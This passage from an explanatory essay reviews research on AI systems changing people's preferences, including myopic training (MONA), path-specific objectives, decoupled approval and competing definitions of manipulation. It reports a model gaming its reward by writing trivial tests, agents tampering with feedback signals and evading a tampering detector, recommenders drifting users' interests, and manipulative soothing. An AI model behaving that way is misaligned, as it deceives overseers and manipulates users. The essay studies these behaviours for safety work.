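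Some populations failed even when the copying happened after every step, so a longer view can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also picks up a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to be receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation, which makes cooperating look better than it is. They found the same effect in Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, even with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. It ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a starting point the researchers chose to favour that result.

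The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that makes a sacrifice at one step has moved to another copy by the next, so a different learner gets the benefit. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, and every Q-learning run passed. But with only ten learners and copying at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

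The news simulation was closer to a real product, though still very crude. It had ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers came back more often if they liked the top article, and always became slightly more interested in its topic. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, in 20 trials with the outer loop and 20 without it. With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader usually dominated the site.

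More accurate recommenders might cause more shift anyway, so the researchers also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. The outer loop caused extra shift only above 60% accuracy, and at low accuracy it caused less shift than ordinary training. The researchers take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. If that holds outside the simulation, a developer who tests a weak version of a system could wrongly conclude that the system doesn't tend to change its users.

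Context swapping didn't work in this setting. All copies of the readership started the same but drifted apart, so a recommender that moved to a new copy met readers with different tastes. Swapping slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and made little difference to the shift when there was one.

Krueger and colleagues built the shift into their simulated readers, so these results are not evidence that real recommenders change anyone. They do show that two systems with the same score can behave differently because developers trained them differently. Latent-knowledge reward has the same limitation, because it fixes what earns reward, but the training method affects which ways of earning it a system finds.

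### How far ahead the system plans

If planning further ahead reveals the incentive to influence people, developers could keep a system's planning horizon short. Carroll and colleagues included myopic reward among their eight rules and also analysed the planning horizon separately. They found that shortening it affects influence in three ways, one of which makes the problem worse.

A short planning horizon prevents some kinds of influence, since a system that plans one year ahead can't discover a campaign that takes five. It can also make influence less worthwhile when the drawbacks come before the benefits. For example, the AI can convert Bob in a single step, but doing so is worthwhile only from the third step onwards. However, a short horizon also keeps the system from accounting for the later harm of influence that pleases people at first.

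Carroll and colleagues prove that long horizons favour influence under fairly broad conditions. Suppose people start with preferences *θ*<sub>0</sub> in state *s*<sub>0</sub>, and one particular action, available in some state the AI can reach, switches them permanently to *θ*<sub>1</sub>. Every action has a certain result. Let *r̄*(*π*, *s*, *θ*) be the average real-time reward per step that policy *π* earns from that starting point over an endless future:

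*r̄*(*π*, *s*, *θ*) = lim<sub>*h*→∞</sub> (1/*h*) × (total real-time reward over *h* steps).

Let *s′* be the state just after the switch, and let *Π*<sub>0</sub> be the set of policies that never cause it. The theorem's condition is that some policy *π* satisfies

*r̄*(*π*, *s′*, *θ*<sub>1</sub>) − max<sub>*π*<sub>0</sub> ∈ *Π*<sub>0</sub></sub> *r̄*(*π*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>0</sub>, *θ*<sub>0</sub>) > *ε*,

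where *ε* is a positive margin. Real-time reward then creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon. In other words, if people could be more satisfied in the long run after the change than they could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will do best by changing them, whatever the change costs at first.

The river town fits these conditions if the residents' new tastes are permanent. Suppose cleaning takes one year and the campaign takes five. The residents rate the river 3 each year until the chosen plan is finished, then 8 if it is clean or 9 if they have come to love the port. Over *H* years, cleaning scores 8*H* − 5 and the campaign scores 9*H* − 30, so the campaign scores higher in any plan longer than 25 years. Cleaning scores higher for horizons between 2 and 24 years, but developers would need to know roughly how long both plans take to choose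 such a horizon. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he recovers when the AI leaves him alone.

No planning horizon is short enough to be safe in every case. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that can show a user either ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait earns a higher reward at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trusting user rates clickbait 10 and news 8, while a disillusioned user rates news 3. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over two steps, clickbait followed by news earns 13, while news followed by clickbait earns 18. A system that plans two steps ahead therefore protects the user's trust until the last step, when there are no later rewards to lose.

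An honest reporter wouldn't stop a one-step system from recommending clickbait. It would correctly report that the user will enjoy the clickbait, and the system wouldn't query it about the disillusionment that follows. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Short-sightedness also gives up useful foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to keep the foresight while removing the incentive, and tested the method on language models. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action *a* in state *s* according to its immediate reward plus all the rewards that later follow from it. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be:

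*r*<sup>I</sup>(*s*, *a*) + *r*<sup>A</sup>(*s*, *a*),

where *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> the overseer's approval. The overseer can take as much trouble as they like over that opinion, but they must not base it on how the action actually turned out.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did much better on the held-back tests. The comparison used ten training runs for each method. An honest reporter would also expose this kind of tampering, because whether a program works is a narrow question and nobody's preferences changed.

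The paper also proves that, at each step, a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but nothing that comes later. It can therefore still gain by manipulating the overseer within a single step. *MONA* gives the example of sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they already believe, and states that the method can't fix it.

Foresight through approval also has a drawback, because the agent won't learn strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging that move in advance would have rated it poorly. The researchers presented the method as preparation for much stronger systems and didn't recommend it for those of 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

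An honest reporter could restore the incentive to influence people if the overseer approves each action according to the reporter's forecast of how satisfied the residents will eventually be. The first invitation to a port festival would then earn approval for everything the finished campaign is expected to achieve. MONA's rule would not prevent this, because it excludes observed outcomes but not forecasts. To keep the protection, the overseer would have to ask the reporter what will happen to the river and then judge that result by their own preferences, much as ARC's outside judge does.

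### Cutting the route through people's preferences

Short-sighted training discards rewards from every later effect of an action, good or bad. A more selective method would discard only the rewards that come through changes in what people want. This requires a model of how an action leads to reward, which a causal influence diagram provides. Friedl and colleagues used these graphs for their impossibility theorem. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to read from such a graph which variables an agent can have an incentive to observe or control. For a single decision, the agent can have an incentive to control a variable if arrows lead from its action to that variable and from there to its reward.

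When the reward depends on an honest reporter's answer about satisfaction, the river town has these routes:

- plan → river → reporter's answer → reward
- plan → residents' preferences → reporter's answer → reward
- plan → river → residents' preferences → reporter's answer → reward
- plan → camera footage, which leads no further

If people scored the footage, the last route would continue through their judgment to the reward. The honest reporter removes that connection, but the plan still affects the reward through the residents' preferences, so the AI still has an incentive to control them.

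Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose cutting the causal arrows that lead into the preferences. They call a part of the world delicate if what it should be like is hard to say and deliberate action can easily damage it, as with a person's political beliefs. Training then rewards the AI only for those effects of its actions that don't pass through anything delicate.

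In practice, this means scoring each plan as though people's preferences had developed as they would under some default action *ā*. Write *w*(*a*, *θ*(*ā*)) for the world that plan *a* would produce among people with those default preferences. The reward is

*S*(*θ*(*ā*), *w*(*a*, *θ*(*ā*))).

Under this score, a plan can gain by satisfying the default preferences better but not by replacing them. If residents who hear no campaign still want to swim, cleaning the river gets 8. The campaign gets 3, because the score is calculated as if the residents had never come to love the port.

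With a path-specific objective, the robot's score also assumes that people will act on their default preferences whatever the robot does. The robot therefore gains nothing by changing people's preferences or behaviour, or by preventing them from changing. Initial reward does not make this assumption, and under it the robot in Overcooked kept a player away from the onions in case the player came to like them and then cooked differently.

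Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the effect with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route would earn 10, but a person is standing on the short route beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The path-specific agent plans as though the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing appears useless and it takes the long route.

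That restraint doesn't stop the agent from taking advantage of an accident. The researchers also gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. When it accidentally knocked the person into the river, it then deliberately took the short way, because its next plan started from the new situation. They consider this sensible in many cases, since the agent adapts to a changed world without having tried to change it. However, the agent also has no reason to pull the person out.

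### What the method needs to know

Developers have to estimate what people's preferences would have been, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do it. The most principled is to simulate a trustworthy default policy and see what people would have come to want under it. If that is too hard, developers can assume a rule for how preferences normally change, or keep preferences as they are when the AI makes its decision. The estimates must not depend on what the AI does, or it will again have an incentive to influence people's preferences.

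Experiments generally can't isolate the effect this method needs for plans of more than one step. The river's condition affects residents' satisfaction directly and also shapes what they want, and the method keeps the first effect while removing the second. A town could measure how residents feel about a clean river, but living beside it could already have changed what they want. No trial can make the river clean for measuring satisfaction but dirty for forming tastes. Developers therefore need a simulation or further assumptions about causes.

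An honest reporter may not be able to give the answer either, because the predictor may never have computed it. The same problem may arise with ARC's averaging over possible selves.

Farquhar and colleagues list other obstacles. Real situations aren't already divided into labelled variables, psychological states are hard to observe, and deciding what counts as delicate is a moral choice. In their own test they marked readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the site, because they thought it acceptable for a recommender to win loyalty by giving good service. Someone who worries about compulsive use might want to mark loyalty as delicate too.

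That test reused the 2020 news simulation. All three ways of estimating the default reduced the drift in readers' interests compared with population-based training alone, and the simulated default policy did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping looked effective at first because it slowed learning, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate and caused more drift.

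The simulated readers' interests still drifted considerably under the path-specific objective. These readers become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it keeps showing people the same favourite topics. It has no incentive to narrow their interests, but doing so is a by-product of predicting well.

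The method is therefore safe only if the delicate thing is also "stable", which Farquhar and colleagues use to mean that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens under exactly the right pressure but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think independently and influences pull them in many directions. This argument seems less convincing when one system chooses most of what a person reads. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the content a person finds most interesting might also radicalise them, and that stability is hard to prove.

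Derek's case shows the same gap for one person. Like natural-shifts reward, the path-specific score gives the AI a reason to talk him into poetry, although the AI gains nothing from the later change in his preferences. The AI has no incentive to control his preferences under the causal-diagram definition, but it does have an influence incentive under Carroll and colleagues' broader definition, because every best policy changes how his preferences develop. Developers who rely on a proof that an AI has no such incentive need to check which definition the proof uses.

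### Asking about actions the AI did not take

Decoupled approval is a narrower method that stops an action from influencing the feedback on that same action. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) motivate it in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* with the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is. The assistant could learn to change the user's preferences so that they are easy to satisfy, or so that the user is simply inclined to give high ratings.

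At each step, the method draws two actions independently from the AI's current policy. The AI carries out one of them, *a*, and asks a supervisor about the other, *k*. Training then makes *k* more or less likely according to the answer. The supervisor considers long-term consequences, so the training itself optimizes only one step ahead. If *a* interferes with the feedback, any resulting gain in approval reinforces whichever action was drawn as *k*, not *a* specifically.

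The guarantee depends on an assumption about the interference. Let *δ*(*s*, *k*) be the supervisor's true approval of *k* in state *s*, and suppose the AI receives

*δ*(*s*, *k*) + *c*,

where *c* may depend on the state that *a* led to but not on *k*. In the policy-gradient version, which adjusts the probability of each action directly, the expected contribution of *c* to the training update is

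E[*c*] × E[∇ log *π*(*k* | *s*)].

The second factor is the average direction in which training would push the policy if every answer were equally favourable. This average is always zero, because training cannot make every action more likely at once. The interference therefore cancels out on average, even if the supervisor never notices it.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks stored the feedback, so the agent could raise its score by pushing them. The table shows results for one task, averaged over two training runs of each agent.

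| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent could not tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

Both approval rows use the policy-gradient version. The detector's failure is a reason to remove incentives instead of relying on detection. The detector had reliably caught another tampering agent, but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and evaded it in 46% of episodes. Approval without decoupling prevented much of the tampering because a short-sighted agent doesn't go looking for the blocks, but the agent still used blocks it came across on its way to the apples.

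This success was against tampering with a signal, which an honest reporter could have revealed by saying that the blocks had moved. Changes in what people want are harder to handle because their effect on a rating often depends on what is being rated. An assistant that leaves its user generally cheerful raises every rating by about the same amount, and decoupling cancels that. But exposing Bob to conspiracy theories raises his rating of exposure and lowers his rating of being left alone, which breaks decoupling's assumption that the effect is the same whatever he rates.

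Training could go wrong by making the AI expose Bob more often, depending on how the AI behaved beforehand. Suppose each trial begins with natural Bob, and the AI exposes him with probability *p* and then asks him to rate an independently chosen action. On average, he rates exposure 200*p* − 100 and doing nothing 10 − 110*p*. If the AI exposes him 10% of the time, these averages are −80 and −1, so training reduces exposure. At 50% they are 0 and −45, so training increases it. The turning point is a little above 35%.

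Uesato and colleagues call an action like this self-aggrandizing because it raises the feedback for itself in particular. They suspect that decoupling may still work if such actions are rare enough at each step, which is consistent with Bob's case, but they leave a proof to later work.

Asking Bob before the AI acts would avoid the problem. Uesato and colleagues describe a version in which a person scores every proposed action before the AI carries it out, but they consider it impractical. A planner with an honest reporter could do this more easily, because the reporter answers questions about plans before anyone carries them out. Developers would have to ask what Bob wants now. If they asked what he will want afterwards, the reporter's truthful answer would include the effect of the exposure.

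Decoupling also has drawbacks. Supervisors have to judge actions whose results they never see, and understand the situation well enough to foresee long-term effects. The experiment avoided this problem by taking approval from a network already trained on the true reward. It used roughly 100 million steps, far more than the number of questions people could answer.

### An honest reporter with the route cut

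Combining the two methods protects against more than either does alone. Developers can't simply cut the route through the camera, because they use the camera to learn about the river. They need an honest reporter to get that information without rewarding faked footage. Cutting the route through people's preferences stops an AI from gaining by changing them, which the reporter can't do.

| What the AI does | Honest reporter only | Preference route cut, people judge the footage | Both |
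|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the river | Gains | Gains | Gains |
| Fakes footage of a clean river | No gain | Gains | No gain |
| Campaigns until residents love the port | Gains | No gain | No gain |
| Stops someone else's campaign | Loses if satisfaction would have risen | No gain | No gain |

The last row separates having no incentive to change preferences from having an incentive to protect them. Krueger and colleagues make this distinction and often prefer the former, because they don't want a system to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. A system rewarded for keeping preferences fixed might hide an article from a resident in case it persuaded her.

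Removing the AI's incentive to influence people's preferences doesn't protect them from influence by others. Suppose a shipping company plans its own campaign for the port. An AI that gets no credit for its effects on preferences gains nothing by exposing the campaign. If the default is that the AI does nothing, that default includes the campaign, and the score uses the tastes the campaign produces. Residents with those tastes rate the dirty river 9 and a clean one 6, so the AI has a reason to leave the river dirty. Using residents' present preferences instead would make the AI clean the river, though they may soon no longer want that.

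Removing the incentive to influence people also means the system is no longer rewarded for welcome changes in their preferences, as happened with natural-shifts reward in Charlie's therapy. This loss is small for a system that runs a town's water supply.

Drift in readers' interests remains a problem even where nobody gains from it. An honest reporter could help, because developers can ask it how far those interests have moved without making the answer part of the reward. The system would then have no direct incentive to produce a reassuring answer. But interests also move as people learn and grow up, so developers couldn't tell from the size of the drift whether to intervene.

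## Whether the reporter could say that a change of preference was illegitimate

To decide when to intervene, developers would have to distinguish acceptable changes in what people want from unacceptable ones. If an honest reporter could make that distinction, developers could ask it whether a plan influences anyone illegitimately and withhold the reward whenever the answer is yes.

One view is that an honest reporter could identify illegitimate influence because it is a fact like any other. A capable predictor will represent that fact, and ambitious elicitation would bring it out, since it also covers questions about influence that a person wouldn't approve of. The other view is that whether influence is illegitimate depends on a standard that people dispute, so a reporter can be perfectly honest and still lack the right standard. The two views are easier to judge if we separate the factual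 questions about an influence from the question of whether it was wrong.

### Two assistants and one change of diet

Alice asked her assistant to keep her off unhealthy food no matter what she said later, but she ended up eating it happily. In a hypothetical case, developers reward two versions of that assistant for her future satisfaction. Both versions bring her from refusing fast food to eating it twice a week, with the same small harm to her health.

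One assistant says openly that it thinks she is being too strict. It shows her accurate studies of her condition, which put the risk well below what she had feared. The other never mentions the studies. Whenever she worries, it comforts her with true remarks about how hard she has been trying or how little one meal matters, until she stops worrying. Suppose too that Alice has always welcomed medical evidence. An honest reporter would then answer like this:

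| Question | Evidence | Soothing |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant tell her anything false? | No | No |
| Would she want fast food if the plan had not run? | No | No |
| Did the search pick the plan for its effect on her wants? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the assistant hide that it was trying to change her mind? | No | Yes |
| Does she understand the risk better than before? | Yes | No |
| Would Alice as she was at the start object if she learned of it? | No | Yes |
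| Would Alice as she is afterwards object if she learned of it? | No | No |

Nobody needs a theory of manipulation to answer these questions, although some are less simple than they look.

Developers can work out from the reporter's forecasts whether the search picked a plan for its effect on Alice's preferences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice at first rates her strict diet 6 and the relaxed one 3, and afterwards rates the relaxed one 9. The plan wins by 9 to 6 but would have lost by 3 to 6 if her preferences had stayed the same, so it won because it changed them. This test gives the same result for both assistants, so choosing an action because it will change someone's mind, as good teachers often do, is not enough to make it sinister.

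This test needs an explicit search that developers can rerun. For systems without one, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss an alternative in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, in which researchers change how the system's actions affect a person and watch whether the system adapts in a way that maintains its influence. If it does, its behaviour looks like the result of planning.

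Hiding also takes several forms. A person may not know how a system makes its decisions, how developers trained it, or that it is running at all. Carroll, Chan and colleagues find it unclear which of these kinds of ignorance should count. Alice knows that her assistant comforts her, but not that it does so because calmer users earn it more reward. The reporter can answer each specific question, but someone has to decide which ones to ask.

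The reporter's answer about whether Alice would object depends on how she learns of the influence. "It cheered you up when you were anxious" and "it worked on you until you cared less about your health" could both be true descriptions of it. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that such differences in wording matter. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, even though both rates give the same information. An honest reporter could predict Alice's reaction to either description without being able to say which is fair.

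### Where the verdict would come from

The table has no row for whether the influence was wrong. Let *f* be all the facts about it and *σ* a standard for judging them. The verdict is then some function

*V* = *g*(*f*, *σ*).

Honesty guarantees *f*, but it doesn't determine which standard the reporter uses to judge influence. Suppose one standard condemns hidden influence and another condemns influence that the person objects to afterwards. The soothing assistant fails the first and passes the second. Two reporters reading the same predictor could therefore apply different standards and give opposite answers without misreporting anything the predictor represents.

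People probably do recognise manipulation readily, and a predictor good enough to forecast their behaviour probably has to model how they do it. Someone who thinks manipulation is a plain fact could argue that the reporter can therefore report it. But the predictor's forecasts only require a model of what people would *call* manipulation, and a reporter that passes this on is giving people's opinion. The human simulator made the same mistake when it answered the question about the diamond with people's opinion.

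A predictor can forecast everything people do and say about manipulation by modelling their opinions alone. It therefore doesn't need to know whether a change of preference was illegitimate, whereas it could not have forecast the camera footage without knowing about the diamond. A moral realist, who believes in moral facts that don't depend on opinion, may expect a capable enough AI to discover them anyway. Perhaps it would, but the need to forecast accurately gives no reason to expect this.

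Developers could train such a reporter on clear cases, labelling brainwashing as illegitimate and ordinary teaching as legitimate, and hope that it generalises. But standards based on hiding, consent and harm may all fit those labels and still give different answers about the soothing assistant. If the people who wrote the labels never settled on one standard, the reporter can't determine which one they meant from the predictor's internal state. With the diamond, by contrast, the hard cases do have a right answer, even though the developers can't see it.

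ARC's wording of the ambitious question avoids part of the dispute because it concerns influence that *the person* would not approve of, which depends on Alice's own view rather than on right and wrong. It remains unsettled which of her views should count when she disapproves at the start and approves at the end, as in the last two rows of the table. Researchers' proposals for defining or detecting manipulation differ in how much weight they give her later approval.

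### Hidden influence and harmful influence

Carroll, Chan and colleagues characterise manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They suggest that a definition could be built from these, but find problems with each.

An incentive to manipulate is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance, and a system with an incentive may never act on it. Requiring intent, in the sense of planning for how a behaviour will affect some objective, excludes accidents such as a manipulative move that a system tries once while exploring. But researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, and both assistants in Alice's case have it.

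Covertness does separate the two assistants. Carroll, Chan and colleagues call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents to it, and coercion if she knows about it but doesn't assent. They place manipulation where people are unaware of the influence, and think covertness is probably a prerequisite for it. By that standard, the first assistant persuades Alice and the second manipulates her. Her later endorsement of the result doesn't change this, because she had no chance to refuse the influence while it was happening.

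The same paper treats deception as only a special case of manipulation, so checking for lies is not enough. For example, you can keep someone off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes.

Other researchers reject the requirement that manipulation be hidden. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives guilt trips as a classic counterexample, since you may know exactly what a relative is doing to you and still give in. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, also hold that people can be manipulated while knowing that it is happening and how it works. By contrast, the definition in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) requires both that the steering be covert and that its objective be hidden from the user. The soothing assistant would no longer meet this definition if its maker told every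 customer that it aims to maximise their satisfaction.

Suppose the assistant tells Alice, "I'm going to comfort you until you stop worrying about food," and then does it. An honest reporter would say that nothing was hidden. Whether Alice was manipulated would depend on which of these researchers defines manipulation correctly.

Judging the change by harm, which is what people most want to prevent, requires choosing between Alice's original and later preferences. One definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off, on balance, without it. Alice's health suffers equally with both assistants, so it can't distinguish them. The soothing left her worse off by her original preferences, but by her later ones it freed her from pointless anxiety.

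Influence can also be objectionable while doing good. Making organ donation the default greatly increases the number of registered donors, mostly through inertia. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that some would call this a beneficial manipulation, while others would see harm in bypassing people's deliberation. Defining manipulation as any intentional influence, harmful or not, would avoid the dispute. But under that definition, software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more would be manipulative, even for a pupil who had asked for that.

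For recommender systems, they suggest asking users afterwards whether they approve of a change in their preferences. This is attractive because it relies on what people say they want. But the soothing assistant's influence would be legitimate by this test and illegitimate under their account of covertness. They acknowledge that the idea is debated, since it assumes that a person's different selves can be compared, and that value judgments would still be needed. Later approval is also weakest as evidence where developers most need it, because an influence strong enough to change what Alice wants may also make her approve of the change.

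### What people want to want

Asking Alice beforehand avoids that weakness. Ashton and Franklin base their approach on meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and wish they liked it. People also care about how their preferences change. They tend to welcome changes that come from learning and experience and resent those that somebody else engineered.

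Ashton and Franklin criticise both the penalty on induced preference shifts and the path-specific objective for not taking into account that some users are glad of the new tastes a recommender gives them. They argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, so a system has to learn which changes its users want.

They propose that a system should forecast how a recommendation would change the user and ask whether she is comfortable with that change before showing it. Film classification similarly warns viewers what a film contains. An honest reporter would make the proposal more practical, because it could supply the forecast and nobody would have to trust the recommender's own description of its effects. Asked beforehand, Alice would presumably agree to see the studies and refuse to be soothed out of her worries, and what she says afterwards would not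 affect the verdict.

Consent of this kind is weaker for large changes than for small ones. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience "transformative" if it changes what a person values and she can't fully imagine it beforehand. Parenthood is the usual example. The reporter could truthfully tell someone that she will love being a parent, but she would still be judging that life by values she expects to lose. Cardiff University's *choosing for changing selves i* describes the problem as a choice between the values she holds when she decides and those she will hold when the effects arrive, which true forecasts don't settle.

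Ashton and Franklin concede that a system required to respect meta-preferences could change those first, and then change the user's ordinary preferences with her approval. The soothing assistant may already have done this to Alice, who now likes fast food and also likes being relaxed about it. Ashton and Franklin expect the extra step to make manipulation harder, since meta-preferences tend to be more stable than passing wants, but they say nobody knows how much harder.

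Developers could close the gap by using only the meta-preferences Alice had before the assistant arrived. But this applies the initial reward approach to meta-preferences, so it risks the same lock-in. If a serious illness later changed her whole attitude to eating, the assistant would still be enforcing views she no longer held. Developers could instead use her preferences about what her meta-preferences should be, but they would again have to decide which point in time to take those from.

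Another possible solution is to ask what Alice would want under ideal conditions, with full information, no pressure and plenty of time to think. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that the choice of these conditions expresses meta-preferences. Someone may feel that their true preferences emerge in the emotional parts of life, and see no reason to defer to a calmer version of themselves. An honest reporter could perhaps say what Alice would want after a month of quiet reflection, but it would still need to know whether she regards quiet reflection as the test of her true preferences. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one, so even with a complete list of what Alice wants to want, someone would still have to weigh those meta-preferences against her ordinary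 preferences.

### A change the person can steer

Ammann's account of legitimate value change covers how a change happens, not whether the new values are good. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the abstract of a workshop paper, argues that people's values are malleable and that some changes to them are legitimate and others aren't. It concludes that AI systems should avoid causing illegitimate changes without hindering legitimate ones.

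Ammann illustrates the difference with jazz. A man who finds it boring suspects that he is missing something, spends weeks listening closely and comes to love it. A woman joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members, and she comes to love it too. Their new tastes are the same, but they differ in how far they directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Someone who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommender kept showing them videos about it falls in between.

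Under this standard, the verdict depends on how the cult member acquired her new taste, even if she is delighted with it. An honest reporter could help apply the standard, because the question "If she had wanted to stop in the third week, could she have?" usually has a factual answer.

The soothing assistant is a harder case for this standard. Alice could have told the assistant to stop at any time, and it would have stopped, but it removed the worry that might have made her want to. A usable standard would have to cover both her control and her motive for using it, and the reporter would have to predict what she would have done if she had still been worried.

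Her original request is also hard to judge, because she deliberately gave up the ability to change course when she asked the assistant to refuse whatever she said later. The assistant should not have accepted if legitimacy requires that people keep that ability, but it should have held her to her word if self-determination includes the right to bind oneself. Ammann presents the account as a starting point and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees. That seems right, but somebody must still choose how much control is enough.

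Preferences can also look suspect when nobody manipulated anyone. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person holds it because the alternatives seem out of reach. In the fable that gives Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* its title, a fox that can't reach the grapes decides they weren't worth having. Some residents of the river town may have stopped wanting to swim long ago because the water was always filthy. If asked whether they would be content without the AI's plan, the reporter would truthfully say yes. That answer shows that the AI didn't cause the preference, but not that the preference should set the reward. The inaction policy therefore can't serve as a general test of legitimacy, even with a perfect forecast of what it would lead to.

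One possible test for both kinds of case is whether people correctly understand why they want what they want. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's view that unconscious influences undermine autonomy by preventing this understanding. The reporter could compare Alice's explanation of her new diet with the real one. If she thinks she relaxed because she had learned more about her condition, she is mistaken. However, the test would count too many preferences as illegitimate, since hardly anyone could correctly explain why they like the music they grew up with. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) still lists as an open question how to tell reliably whether an AI agent is giving someone genuine moral assistance or subtly manipulating them.

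### One structure with two stories

Carroll and colleagues use the cases of Bob and Diana to argue that a formal model isn't always enough to determine the right answer. The two models have the same structure, so no rule that uses only the structure can leave Bob alone and also get Diana off the couch.

An environment could contain both cases, with the AI starting at random in one or the other. A designer couldn't then get that result with a single objective, although either case would be easy by itself. Carroll and colleagues think any system that works in open-ended settings such as social media faces this problem, since it will meet countless choices of this sort.

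One could object that a model is faulty if it leaves out anything relevant to the verdict. They reply that including everything would be very hard in practice, especially if it all has to take the form of ratings. They also see no reason why the two cases couldn't produce the same numbers, even if developers somehow had each person's true ratings.

Meta-preferences would be a natural addition. Tired Diana dislikes being nudged but may well wish she were someone who exercised. Natural Bob presumably does not want to become a conspiracy theorist. Let *M*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*θ* → *θ′*) be how someone with preferences *θ* rates a change to *θ′*. If it is positive for Diana and negative for Bob, the models are no longer identical, and a rule can treat the two cases differently. Other facts would also distinguish the cases, such as whether the influence was hidden or left the person with false beliefs.

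An honest reporter could supply all of this because it reads a predictor that represents conspiracy theories and couches, not just a table of numbers. The argument is therefore weaker against an ambitious reporter than against a rule for computing reward.

But adding a fact to the model doesn't determine how much weight it should have. A rule that allows Diana's nudge because *M* is positive relies on the standard that people's wishes about themselves outrank their wishes of the moment. Someone who thinks tired adults are entitled to be left in peace can accept every fact about Diana, including that she will be grateful tomorrow, and still reject the nudge. When two people agree on all the facts and disagree about the verdict, a fuller description can't resolve their disagreement.

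### Limits on how preferences form

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran focus on governing the process by which preferences form rather than on judging particular changes. They regard AI influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, so they aim to keep it within limits.

In their model the AI's actions affect the world, the person's preferences *θ*<sub>*t*</sub> and her beliefs *b*<sub>*t*</sub>. The design of the interaction, such as how the system frames options, affects them as well. Preferences have layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. The AI tries to improve an estimate of the person's true well-being, but it may use only policies that meet certain constraints. Kanwal and Tran propose five:

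| Constraint | Condition |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Σ *γ*<sup>*t*</sup>*D*<sub>coh</sub>(*θ*<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*</sub>) ≤ *ε*<sub>coh</sub>, where *D*<sub>coh</sub> measures conflict between layers in situation *s*<sub>*t*</sub> and *γ* discounts later conflict |
| Reflective endorsement | *D*<sub>refl</sub>(*τ*; *θ*<sub>*T*</sub>) ≤ *ε*<sub>refl</sub>, where *D*<sub>refl</sub> measures dissatisfaction with the whole course of events *τ*, judged by the final preferences |
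| Bounded influence | Σ *Δ*(*t*) ≤ *B*, and *Δ*(*t*) ≤ *δ*<sub>max</sub> at every step, where *Δ*(*t*) is the distance between expected preferences under the AI's policy and under a baseline policy |
| Epistemic integrity | E[error(*b*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)] ≤ error(*b*<sub>*t*</sub>) for every belief that shapes preferences |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | No formula: the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should protect her ability to shape her own future |

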